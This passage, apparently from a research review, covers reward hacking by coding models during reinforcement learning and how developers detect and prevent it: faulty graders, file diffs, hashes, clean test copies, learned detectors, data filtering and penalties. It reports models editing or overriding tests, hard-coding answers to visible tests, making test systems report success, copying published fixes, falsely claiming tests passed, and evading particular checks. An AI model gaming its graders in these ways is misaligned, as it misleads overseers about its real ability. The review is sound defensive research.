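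Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for these rates are wide, running from about 18 to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from about 10 to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench sample also comes from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects. A better attacker might find more hackable tasks, as the extra rounds did. The rates could also be too high, because running the tests shows only that a patch passes, and the definition of a successful attack includes no separate check that the patch is wrong.

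A much larger audit by Liu and colleagues found a similar rate. They started with 21,099 tasks from three public collections, including R2E-Gym, and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch, which is the standard check for such datasets. A language model with access to the reference patch then wrote plausible wrong patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. In 5,351 tasks, or 30.0%, a wrong patch earned the full reward. The model also judged that in 926 tasks the reference patch, which is used to check the tests, did not fix the reported problem.

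A hackable task does harm only if models produce the wrong patches. Rajan looked for signs of this in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks with the same human difficulty rating, the models' pass rate was 14.14 percentage points higher on the hackable ones. This result is less certain than the number of models suggests, because they all attempted the same 14 hackable and 35 other tasks. If those 14 happened to be easier in a way the ratings didn't reflect, every model would show the same gap. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests did little damage. Leaky tests for short Python exercises raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

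Rajan then tried to repair 11 tasks that had scored poorly on a combined measure of quality. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes a new test that is supposed to block a known wrong patch.
2. A program runs the test on the reference solution and discards it if the correct code fails.
3. A language model judges three times whether the test would catch the wrong patch, and the majority decides. If the new tests do not yet cover every known wrong patch, the procedure tries again, for up to three rounds.

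The second step was essential. In an earlier version without it, the judge declared 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. Rajan ran 8 of the tests the judge had approved, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct solution. One of those six expected the function escape() to decode HTML symbols, when its purpose is to encode them. With the second step in place, the program discarded 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, and the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks for $3.60 in model calls. Without retries, it would have repaired only 3.

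The count of 9 still depends partly on the judge. The program runs each new test on the correct solution, but in the main procedure the judge predicts whether the test would fail on the wrong patch. The wrong patches were already available, so the program could have checked this by running the tests on them too.

### Training with a faulty grader and an exact oracle alongside

Measuring how much an oracle's mistakes matter requires a task where researchers can damage the grader on purpose and still know the true reward of every rollout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from access rules like those that decide whether a software agent may use a tool. Each situation has ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request, and the rules either allow or block the request. There are only 124,416 possible situations,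 so a program can compute exactly which features determine each decision.

The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that mattered. The true reward is high if the explanation cites all the features that a minimal explanation needs and few irrelevant ones. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact grader and seven kinds of damaged grader. The exact oracle scored every rollout in the background. Before reinforcement learning, the model's true reward on new sets of rules was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from repeated runs.

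| Grader used in training | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any set of features that is enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
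| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

Neither the grader in the second row nor the one in the third penalizes irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it cited eight features when three determined the decision. One run with the second-row grader would have looked successful from the reward curve alone. It ended with a proxy reward of 0.940 on new rules, but its true reward was 0.667, lower than before training.

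The grader that checked only the decision failed in another way, by giving most groups equal rewards. Nearly every rollout had the right decision, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreadings also did harm when they were frequent. With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature affects about 80% of rollouts.

Other grading mistakes made little difference. The grader with the outdated rules gave scores far below the true ones, yet the model ended up about as good as with the exact grader. Under GRPO, a grader that marks every rollout in a group down by a similar amount still reinforces the better ones. The damage depends on how often the grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, and on whether its errors tend to raise or lower scores. For the same amount of misranking, graders that tended to score too high did about 2.3 times as much damage in these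 runs as those that tended to score too low.

That number is not a reliable guide to other settings. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and numerical settings, the grader in the second row caused a loss in all ten runs, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations, but none accounted for the difference. The largest model had only four billion parameters, and the task was to explain rules rather than write code.

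The direction of the effect still matters for software. Tests that miss cases make generous errors, accepting wrong answers, while time limits and over-strict tests make harsh errors, rejecting correct ones. A developer with a limited budget for improving an oracle would therefore do better to start with the wrong answers it accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend measuring a grader's misranking on sample answers of known quality before training. They needed only 60 situations for this, though exact verdicts were free in their setting.

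## Tamper detectors: file diffs, hashes and protected graders

A tamper detector can look for changes to protected material by, for example, comparing files or logging every access. A developer can also grade with a copy of the tests that the model cannot reach, so that editing the model's own copy does not change the grade. These methods work well when a model interferes with the grader, but a model can also cheat without doing so.

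### How each check works

A file diff starts with a saved copy of every protected file. When the rollout ends, a program compares each file with its saved copy and lists the lines that differ. A rule then determines which differences count as tampering, and the strictest rule forbids any change.

The developer has to save the copies after setting up the workspace. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small programming model from Microsoft, describes a project for which about 200 of 220 submissions contained identical changes to configuration files. The container setup had made those changes, but in a diff against the project's original code they would have looked like the model's edits.

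The program also needs a list of the files that should exist. If it compares only the files it finds, a model that deletes the tests will pass. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study checks that pass because the thing they check is missing. They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent workflows, in code that had already passed review.

A hash can detect that a file has changed, as a diff does, but with less storage. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. The developer stores the string before the rollout and computes it again afterwards. If the two strings differ, the file has changed, but they don't show how, so a hash cannot distinguish a deleted test from an extra blank line.

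Comparing syntax trees avoids flagging layout changes. A parser turns each version of the test file into a tree of its statements and values, leaving out spacing and comments. A program can then match test cases between versions and find the ones that the model removed or altered. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to sort test files into seven groups, including files with only format changes, files with edits that leave the test cases as strict as before, and files with weakened test cases.

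Diffs, hashes and syntax trees compare the start of a rollout with its end. They miss a change that the model reverses before the end, and they don't show which files it read. An access log covers both by recording reads and writes as they happen, along with the names of the file and the program that opened it. The log can still be incomplete, for example if the logger runs inside one program and misses files that another program opens.

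Grading with a clean copy replaces the comparison with a procedure:

1. The developer keeps the original tests outside the model's workspace.
2. When the model finishes, a program takes only the files that the task allowed it to change.
3. The program puts these files into a fresh workspace together with the original tests.
4. It runs the tests there, and only this result counts.

### Detecting tampering and preventing it

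Detection records tampering, but the developer still has to decide what reward the rollout should get. Prevention stops tampering from changing the grade, but using a clean copy of the grading files doesn't by itself record that the model tried to tamper with them.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured the effects of both. Two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, worked on three machine learning tasks: assessing credit risk, recognising images and judging the sentiment of sentences. An agent could edit all the code in its workspace, so it could cheat by changing the script that computed its score or by letting its training code read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of rules, called trust regimes. To measure the worst case, they ran a scripted attacker that tried both methods in every episode, with 120 episodes per regime and model.

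| Regime | How the score is computed | Test data during training | Script tampering succeeded | Data leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | By the agent's copy of the script | Readable | 100% | 100% |
| evalhashlock | By a clean copy, with a hash to record edits | Readable | 0% | 100% |
| train_deny | By the agent's copy of the script | Blocked | 100% | 0% |
| full_locked | By a clean copy, with a hash to record edits | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

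Each protection stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other. In the evalhashlock regime, the clean copy reduced successful tampering to zero, while the hash only recorded the attempts.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran two kinds of unscripted agent, which were told to improve the score and given no instructions about tampering. In half of the episodes, the agent tried to change the evaluation. The log showed no attempts to read the test data. When the evaluation script was editable, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, and using the clean copy reduced this to zero. The figure of one half pools both kinds of agent, so one kind could have tampered every time and the other never.

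The detectors raised no false alarms in 120 harmless episodes per regime and model. However, the harmless agent made no edits, so this result doesn't show how often the detectors would flag legitimate ones. The episodes do support Atinafu and Cohen's decision to label a mismatch between the reported and trusted scores inconclusive unless the hash or the log also shows tampering. In the mutable regime, the two scores differed in 7 of the 120 harmless episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of the 120 with Qwen. Treating every mismatch as tampering would have produced false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.3%.

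Full protection added about 2% to the median running time of the harmless agent's episodes. With the unscripted agents, the two regimes that used a clean copy added 25 to 31%, while blocking the test data alone added a few per cent at most. The overhead differs between agents because the unscripted ones make edits and evaluate repeatedly, so the protected regimes run more trusted evaluations and checks. The harmless agent changes nothing, so its episodes are short.

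The 25 to 31% overhead therefore comes mostly from repeated trusted evaluation, since hashing a short script takes almost no time. A developer who grades each rollout once, at the end, can run the clean copy instead of the model's copy and should add little overhead.

Locking the tests may also reduce the number of attempted shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with a neutral instruction to make the tests pass. The model took a shortcut in 593 of 3,040 rollouts (19.5%) when it could edit the tests, and in 37 of 4,000 (0.9%) when the tests were read-only. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but the gap is large. When the prompt said that recognising the example inputs counted as success, the rate with read-only tests rose to 21.6%, so locking the tests did little to prevent shortcuts once the model had a reason to hard-code its answers.

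### Whether hacking equals tampering

Khalifa and colleagues write that in Countdown-Code "hacking equals file tampering", so a diff can replace the oracle. This holds only if every hack changes a protected file and every change to a protected file is part of a hack.

A diff for this game has to treat the two files differently. The model must edit solution.py to answer, so a rule against any change would flag every honest solution. The check has to parse the file and compare the numbers and the target with the originals, while allowing a new value for expr. It should also reject extra statements, because a later line could overwrite the target. The rule for test.py can be stricter, but the model has to write out both files in full, so a character-by-character comparison would flag small copying slips, such as a different indent. A syntax-tree comparison would ignore them as long as the meaning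 of the code stayed the same.

More simply, a program can extract expr from the returned file and run the original test on it with the original numbers and target. In this game, that amounts to computing the true reward. In most software tasks, however, a clean run shows only whether the code passes the tests, which don't catch every error.

Practically every hack in the earlier breakdown changed the test or the target, which supports the idea that hacks require edits, but the game may allow an exception. The test checks which characters an expression contains, so a filter that accepts `*` for multiplication also accepts `**`, which means a power in Python. With the numbers 2 and 3, `2**3` reaches 8 and passes the unmodified test, although the game allows only the four basic operations. If the true reward enforces that rule, this is a reward hack with no tampering.

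The converse fails more often, because a rollout that attempts a hack can still reach the right answer. Tampering can also fail, for instance when the rewritten test contains a syntax error, in which case the rollout gets no reward.

Failed attempts at reward hacking can greatly outnumber successful ones. Jiang and colleagues labelled each rollout for whether the model took a shortcut and whether that shortcut passed the visible tests with a wrong answer. Among 15,200 rollouts with editable tests, they found 2,478 shortcuts, of which only 333 succeeded. An oracle that flagged only successful hacks would have missed 87% of the attempts.

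A detector's performance can depend on whether its training data labels failed hacking attempts as cheating or honest. Detectors are often measured by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random cheating rollout a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Jiang and colleagues calculated AUC within each problem, so that a detector could not gain by recognising which problems invite cheating. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on successful hacks had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for finding attempts, and most did worse than guessing, partly because their training data labelled failed attempts as honest. The same kinds of detector scored 0.95 to 0.998 when trained on all attempts.

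The right label depends on the purpose. Reward hacks are the right count for a developer who wants to know how far the training reward overstates the model's ability. Attempts are a better measure of whether the model is learning to interfere with its grader, since a method that fails on one task may succeed on another.

### Answers fitted to the visible tests

The hard-coding that Khalifa and colleagues found on HumanEval leaves every protected file unchanged. They also found it, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The table shows what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

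| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after Countdown-Code training | LeetCode, after Countdown-Code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after SFT) | 17% | 10% |

One example task was to find the largest proper divisor of a number. Both visible tests had the answer 1, and the model's function returned 1 for every input. This function would pass even a clean copy of the visible tests.

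The percentages come from a language model, GPT-5-nano, which looked for values copied from the tests and for constant answers. Its instructions covered only hard-coding, so the percentages do not measure how often the models also edited the test file. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, with Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

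Tests that the model has not seen can reveal hard-coding, but they also catch ordinary mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues describe a sorting solution that passed the visible tests but probably fails others because it overlooks a boundary case. They classify it as a bug because the method was general and the code contained no values from the tests.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, used held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that read the problem and the final solution and classified the approach as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. In the most thorough version, five language models judged each solution, and a person reviewed every case that any method flagged.

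Held-out tests could also miss reward hacking. Agents often combined a general algorithm with special treatment of the visible cases, and such programs passed many of the held-out tests. The researchers therefore flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed even one held-out test, a rule that also sends many bugs to the human reviewer. They found language-model judges much more effective and dropped the held-out tests in part of their evaluation. They still checked for test edits, which a judge that reads only the solution file cannot detect.

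### Legitimate edits to tests

The model has no good reason to change the test in the Countdown game, but programmers often change tests in ordinary software work. A new feature needs new tests, and a fix that changes a program's output makes the old expected output wrong. A detector that flags every edited test will flag many of these legitimate edits.

Kim and colleagues examined 2,499 runs of FrogNano, their four-billion-parameter model, on the SWE-bench Verified bug reports. Their harness, the software that runs the model and grades its work, discards changes to any file that the hidden tests will replace. Simple rules searched the commands and edits for suspicious patterns and flagged 546 runs. Language-model judges reviewed those runs and confirmed 31 (5.7%) as attempted hacks, so there were about 17 false alarms for each confirmed attempt. Kim and colleagues also give the share of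 runs with an attempt as 2.5% and as 3.07%, but 31 out of 2,499 is 1.2%.

Their 17 categories separate signals that can establish a hack from those that only justify a closer look. The table groups the main ones.

| Signal | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model removed or relaxed a check in an existing test, or made the test be skipped | Counts as a hack | It hides a failure |
| It changed how the test system selects or judges tests | Counts as a hack | It interferes with the measurement |
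| It obtained the hidden tests, or copied the published fix from a hidden source | Counts as a hack | The task was to work without them |
| It wrote a special case for the reported example or suppressed the error message | Counts as a hack | The underlying fault remains |
| It edited a file that the hidden tests also change | Closer look | Usually a legitimate new or updated test |
| It downloaded something from a code-hosting site | Closer look | Bug reports often link to example code |
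| It read the project's history | Closer look | Programmers do this to find when a fault appeared |
| It said that tests passed without having run them successfully | Noted separately | This is misleading but does not change the grade |

An edited test is thus only a reason to check whether the model weakened it. The judge does this by comparing the edit with the reference patch. If the new expectation would also hold after the correct fix, the model was adapting the test to the new behaviour. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the correct fix removed an error that the old test expected, so a model that replaced this expectation with the new result had done nothing wrong. Some cases remain unclear, such as a strict test that matches the model's own incorrect fix. About five of the judgments on weakened tests were borderline.

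This comparison needs a reference solution and a model that can interpret it, so it costs much more than a diff. Kim and colleagues limited the cost by sending only the 546 flagged runs to the judges, which meant that any hack the rules missed never reached a judge.

They also record separately whether a hack was present and whether it could have affected the grade. If a model weakens a test that the harness later overwrites, the hack is present but ineffective, whereas weakening a test that the harness doesn't overwrite can hide damage to other parts of the program. Kim and colleagues report no effective hacks in FrogNano's results. That is plausible for edits to the graded tests, which the harness discards, but doubtful for copied fixes, because the worked example they give of a confirmed effective hack is a run with signs of having downloaded the published fix.

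### Interference outside the test files

A model can interfere with grading even when it cannot reach the test file. In many test systems, the submitted program runs in the same process as the tests, and the system loads configuration files from the same folder. Code in the submission can then affect how the tests run or how the system reports their results. Wong, Engels and Nanda built such a loophole into their training environment, and the model used it to replace the test function from within its own answer.

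Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three known methods of this kind. Their grader added its test file only after the model had finished, so the model could not edit it. All four models still learned during reinforcement learning to make the test system report success. A diff of the test file would have shown no changes. A diff of the whole folder would reveal an added configuration file, but it would not flag interference from within the solution, because the model is supposed to write that code.

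Hu and colleagues looked for the three methods in the submitted code. A match shows that the code contains the method, but not that the method caused the pass. The relevant lines may never run, or the answer may be correct anyway. They therefore also ran each submission through a strict grader, which starts the program in a separate process, ignores the model's configuration files and compares the returned values itself. They count a submission $s$ as a confirmed hack only if three conditions hold:

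$$D(s) \neq \emptyset, \qquad E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1, \qquad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0$$

Here $D(s)$ is the set of known methods found in the code, $E_{\text{leaky}}$ is the ordinary grader's verdict and $E_{\text{strict}}$ is the strict grader's verdict. Failing the strict grader would not be enough on its own, because that grader may reject a program for unrelated reasons.

Protecting the grader does not catch hard-coded answers. The strict grader uses the same test cases as the ordinary one, so a program that has memorised the expected outputs passes both. The two Qwen models in the study passed the strict grader on some tasks, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to hard-coded answers.

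### Learned detectors

Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on rollouts from Qwen3-8B. It uses the activations that the model computes anyway while writing its code, and it can also use features of the finished files. The next table compares the detector with simpler checks, with times given per rollout.

| Detector | Time | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for any edited test | negligible | 0.920 | 0.500 |
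| Features from comparing syntax trees | 0.41 ms | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| The same, plus a search for test values in the solution | 1.2 ms | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to look for shortcuts | 35.7 ms | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Activations only | 3.2 ms | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations plus file features | 8.4 ms | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The flag for an edited test works well, but only when the model can edit tests. When it could, 98.2% of the shortcuts changed the tests, so much of the flag's remaining error probably comes from harmless edits. Comparing syntax trees reduces that error, but the score of 0.988 may be somewhat too high because the language model that labelled the data was given the same comparison.

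Searching the solution for values from the visible tests makes the largest difference when the tests are read-only, and it adds less than a millisecond. Much of the hard-coding in this dataset was therefore easy to find without using the model's activations. The prompt said hard-coding was acceptable, so disguising it served no purpose.

All of these detectors are fast. On a single machine processing one rollout at a time, the syntax-tree features would take about a minute for the 160,000 rollouts of a Countdown-Code run, and the full detector about 22 minutes. The larger expense is labeling rollouts for training and testing, which a diff doesn't require. GPT-5.4 labeled 136,900 rollouts, nearly as many as in that whole run.

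A learned detector also needs a threshold, and the right threshold can shift when the prompt changes. Jiang and colleagues set one that flagged 1% of honest rollouts. After they removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt, the activation-based detectors flagged 1.5 to 3.0% of honest rollouts when the tests were editable.

### What each check catches, misses and wrongly flags

| Check | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
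|---|---|---|---|
| Diff or hash of the test file | Any lasting edit to the tests | Changes to the problem, added configuration files, hard-coded answers, copied fixes | Reformatted tests and legitimate updates |
| Diff of all files, with a list of permitted changes | Edits to the tests, the problem data and the configuration | Hard-coded answers, interference from within the solution, copied fixes | Harmless changes that the list does not foresee |
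| Syntax-tree comparison of the tests | Removed or weakened test cases | Anything outside the files it compares | Test updates that a correct fix requires |
| File-access log | Reading of hidden data, and edits that the model later reversed | Hard-coded answers, and files opened by programs that the log does not cover | Ordinary reading of a project's files and history |
| Clean copy of the tests | Prevents edits to the tests from counting, but records no attempts | Hard-coded answers, copied fixes, and interference from within the solution unless it runs separately | Nothing as tampering, but it can fail correct work that depends on a discarded file |
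| Held-out tests | Hard-coded answers that fail on new inputs | Hacks mixed with a general solution, copied fixes | Ordinary bugs |
| Language-model judge | Hard-coding and suspicious special cases | Changes to files it does not see | Unusual but honest solutions |
| Learned detector | Test edits and hard-coding like those in its training data | Possibly new methods of cheating | A few per cent of honest rollouts, depending on the threshold |

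## Filtering the training data once, before reinforcement learning

Developers who build SFT data from a stronger model's attempts usually keep whatever passes the tests, so successful hacks stay in the data. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues left roughly 187 hacks by o4-mini among the 15,599 examples, about 1.2%.

Those puzzles stayed in the data because o4-mini cheated on them. If it had failed without cheating, they would have dropped out. They gave the student model examples of cheating when stuck. SFT made five passes over the data, so each student was trained on a hack about 935 times.

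*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a commercial developer's report on a model for command-line work, warns that hacking can contaminate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The developer excludes confirmed hacks from training and can flag suspicious attempts for further review.

### Clean data followed by the same training

Khalifa and colleagues tested the filter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had hacked most. They removed every example that passed the test but had a true reward of 0. This removed almost no data, leaving about 15,400 examples. They ran SFT on these and then repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they compared. An instruction not to modify the test also suppressed hacking, but the true reward settled near 0.4 with a mild wording and fell to zero with a strict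 one.

The comparison is good evidence that the 187 hacks caused the cheating in this model. It is weaker evidence of how well clean data protects a model, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not hacked in this environment when it was trained with reinforcement learning without SFT, so the filter only restored its earlier behavior. Khalifa and colleagues did not try the filter on either of the two models that had found the loophole by themselves.

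An experiment outside programming supports the same conclusion. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with a language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 of these patterns in the SFT data, each making up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0% of the examples. On hard problems, the model later exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 21 runs. With nothing planted in the data, it exploited none in three runs of 300 steps, even though those runs used the grader that was easiest to fool.

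### The share of hacks or their number

Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in a dataset of 2,000 examples to test whether the resistant models had simply seen too few hacks. The table shows roughly where the hacking rate levelled off during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% (100 hacks) | 10% (200 hacks) | 20% (400 hacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% | 45–52% |
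| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking started latest with 5% hacks. Going from 10 to 20% made little difference to the final rate.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks determines the effect. They contrast this with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number needed also stayed about the same in fine-tuning when the researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

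The 2,000-example experiment can't show whether the share or the number of hacks matters, because doubling one also doubles the other when the dataset size is fixed. Llama-3.2-3B allows a better comparison because it was also in the main experiment. It stayed below 20% there after seeing about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000. Fewer hacks had a much larger effect, which suggests that the share matters. But the larger dataset also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, so the model may have cheated less because it had learned to play the game better.

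Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models differ from those of Souly and colleagues because theirs are much smaller. But this is doubtful, since Souly and colleagues included models well below three billion parameters. A more likely reason is that Souly and colleagues' ordinary examples never contain the trigger phrase, so they do little to counteract the backdoor. In Countdown-Code, honest and dishonest examples answer the same kind of prompt, so each honest example makes cheating a little less likely.

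### How many hacks a filter can miss

Few filters catch everything, and 1.2% was enough to corrupt two models. Lyu and colleagues provide a way to estimate what a leaky filter would allow. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it can expect in each training step, before training has changed the model:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses in which the model uses the pattern, and FPR is the grader's false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts the pattern. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. By the time it took hold, each such pattern had been rewarded in between 234 and 804 responses.

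Both their experiment and Countdown-Code use 256 rollouts per step. In Countdown-Code the grader accepts nearly every working override of the test, so the FPR is about 1. If the model hacks at the same rate after SFT as the examples in its SFT data, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded hacks per step. The table extends this estimate to filters of different quality.

| Hacks the filter catches | Hacks left | Share of data | Rewarded hacks per step | Steps to collect 234–804 |
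|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 1.2% | 3.1 | 76–260 |
| Half | about 94 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 150–520 |
| 90% | about 19 | 0.12% | 0.3 | 750–2,600 |
| 99% | about 2 | 0.01% | 0.03 | 7,500–26,000 |

The top row roughly fits what happened, since hacking rose within about 100 steps. However, the table assumes a constant rate, and GRPO makes a rewarded hack more frequent as training proceeds. In the maths experiments, the winning patterns collected rewards at up to 3.4 times their initial rate. A filter that catches 90% would last through a 625-step Countdown-Code run at the constant rate, but could fail after about 220 steps at the higher one. The 99% filter would still hold for more than 2,000 steps. On this estimate, an imperfect filter mostly delays hacking, and a longer run needs a better filter.

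These numbers are rough, because the same contaminated data could do no visible harm in one run and a great deal in another. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, found that when hacking starts depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Task difficulty also matters. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on problems that the model could rarely solve, and never in the 12 runs on easy ones.

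A filter also has to cover every method of cheating. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one planted pattern, and each time the model exploited a different pattern.

### Whether a diff can replace the oracle

A diff that covers the test, the numbers and the target would probably filter the Countdown-Code data at least as well as the oracle. If o4-mini found a correct expression but also rewrote the test as a precaution, the oracle would keep the example and the student would learn to rewrite tests. The diff would remove the example, and the dataset would lose only one of its 15,599 examples. A developer who has both checks can drop everything that either one flags. Nobody has yet reported training on the diff-filtered data, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

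In ordinary software tasks, a diff doesn't catch hard-coded answers or copied fixes, so a developer may have a language model read the attempts instead. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model had to decide which of 40 attempts were hacks, given the task description, the record of the agent's actions and the final result. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts. A filter with those error rates would discard more than 9,600 honest examples from the Countdown-Code data and leave about 122 hacks, raising the share of hacks from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

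Forty attempts are a small sample, and language-model judges did much better in *EvilGenie*, probably because the cheating was visible in the submitted code. According to *BenchShield*, reliable labels also drew on the grader's source code, the record of how the attempt reached its reward, and the configuration of the environment. A developer who wants to filter later should store these when the teacher produces the data, because they may not be recoverable from a transcript alone.

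### When clean outcomes are not enough

Filtering answers by their results can leave traces of cheating in the reasoning. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and 28% of its answers contained such a special case. They then trained the model on only the answers without special cases, replacing the system prompt with a neutral one. After training, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

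Azarbal searched the dataset of only 146 examples by hand and removed two or three special cases that a language-model judge had overlooked. The filter left the reasoning in place. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. When the researchers trained on the same answers but kept the original system prompt, hacking fell, so the honest answers themselves were not harmful. The model apparently learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, which sometimes leads to a hack.

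The effect depended on how often the model already hacked. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. Azarbal and colleagues think swapping prompts is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. In Countdown-Code, nobody urged o4-mini to cheat, which may be why removing bad outcomes was enough. The risk is greater for a developer who provokes hacks on purpose, perhaps to study them, and then reuses the honest attempts as training data.

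A teacher model can also pass on a tendency through data that has nothing to do with cheating. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) made a Qwen model cheat at chess by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Its opponent was a chess program that it could beat only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. The altered model then continued 100,000 lists of numbers, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on those lists. The copy hacked in 58.3% of its games, versus 10.9% for the original. Copies trained on numbers from an unaltered model, or from one with a random vector added, did not hack more than the original.

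A list of numbers contains no hack for an oracle, diff or reader to find. The conditions were special, though, because the teacher and student started as the same model, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as from the text. In a related test on counting letters, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between models from different families. Countdown-Code used text from an OpenAI model to train Qwen and Llama models, so this kind of transfer probably played no part. It matters more to a company that trains each new model on the output of the last one. Such a company would need to measure how often the teacher hacks, since inspecting the data would not be enough.

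*OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two training runs on science questions, with answers graded by a language model against a list of criteria. The first run began with supervised fine-tuning on answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the criteria. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the student model increasingly stated that its answers met the criteria without supplying the content. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. Instructing the grader to ignore such statements lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.404. The second run began with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them word by word. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and the same instruction hardly changed its score. The two runs differed in their whole first stage, so the comparison does not prove that the teacher's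 answers caused the problem. If they did, filtering them for correctness would have helped little, because a correct answer can also teach the student to write for the grader.

### The incentive that filtering leaves in place

Filtering keeps the model from learning to hack from the training data, but it doesn't close the loophole. In Countdown-Code, two models found the loophole without any SFT. Filtering makes hacks rarer early in RL, but once a model happens to find one, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would if the data had not been filtered.

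Xiaomi's engineers trained their model on corrected versions of its hacks, which a filter would simply have removed. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, they collected cases in which the model had cheated, then made it reflect on the faulty reasoning, rewrite that step and continue honestly. They used the corrected examples, in which the original mistake was still recognisable, in a training stage before reinforcement learning. They found that this improved the model's alignment, but they give no separate measurement of the effect.

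## Penalising detected hacks during reinforcement learning

A penalty lowers the reward of every rollout that a detector flags. Unlike a filter, it makes exploiting the loophole less rewarding. How large the penalty must be depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in the group.

### Three penalties on Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on the contaminated data, which had led it to hack in 96.3% of its rollouts without protection. They set the penalty $p$ to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, so a detected hack still received a reward of $1 - p$. The true reward determined which rollouts were flagged, so the detector made no mistakes.

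All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The true reward recovered and kept improving for the rest of training.
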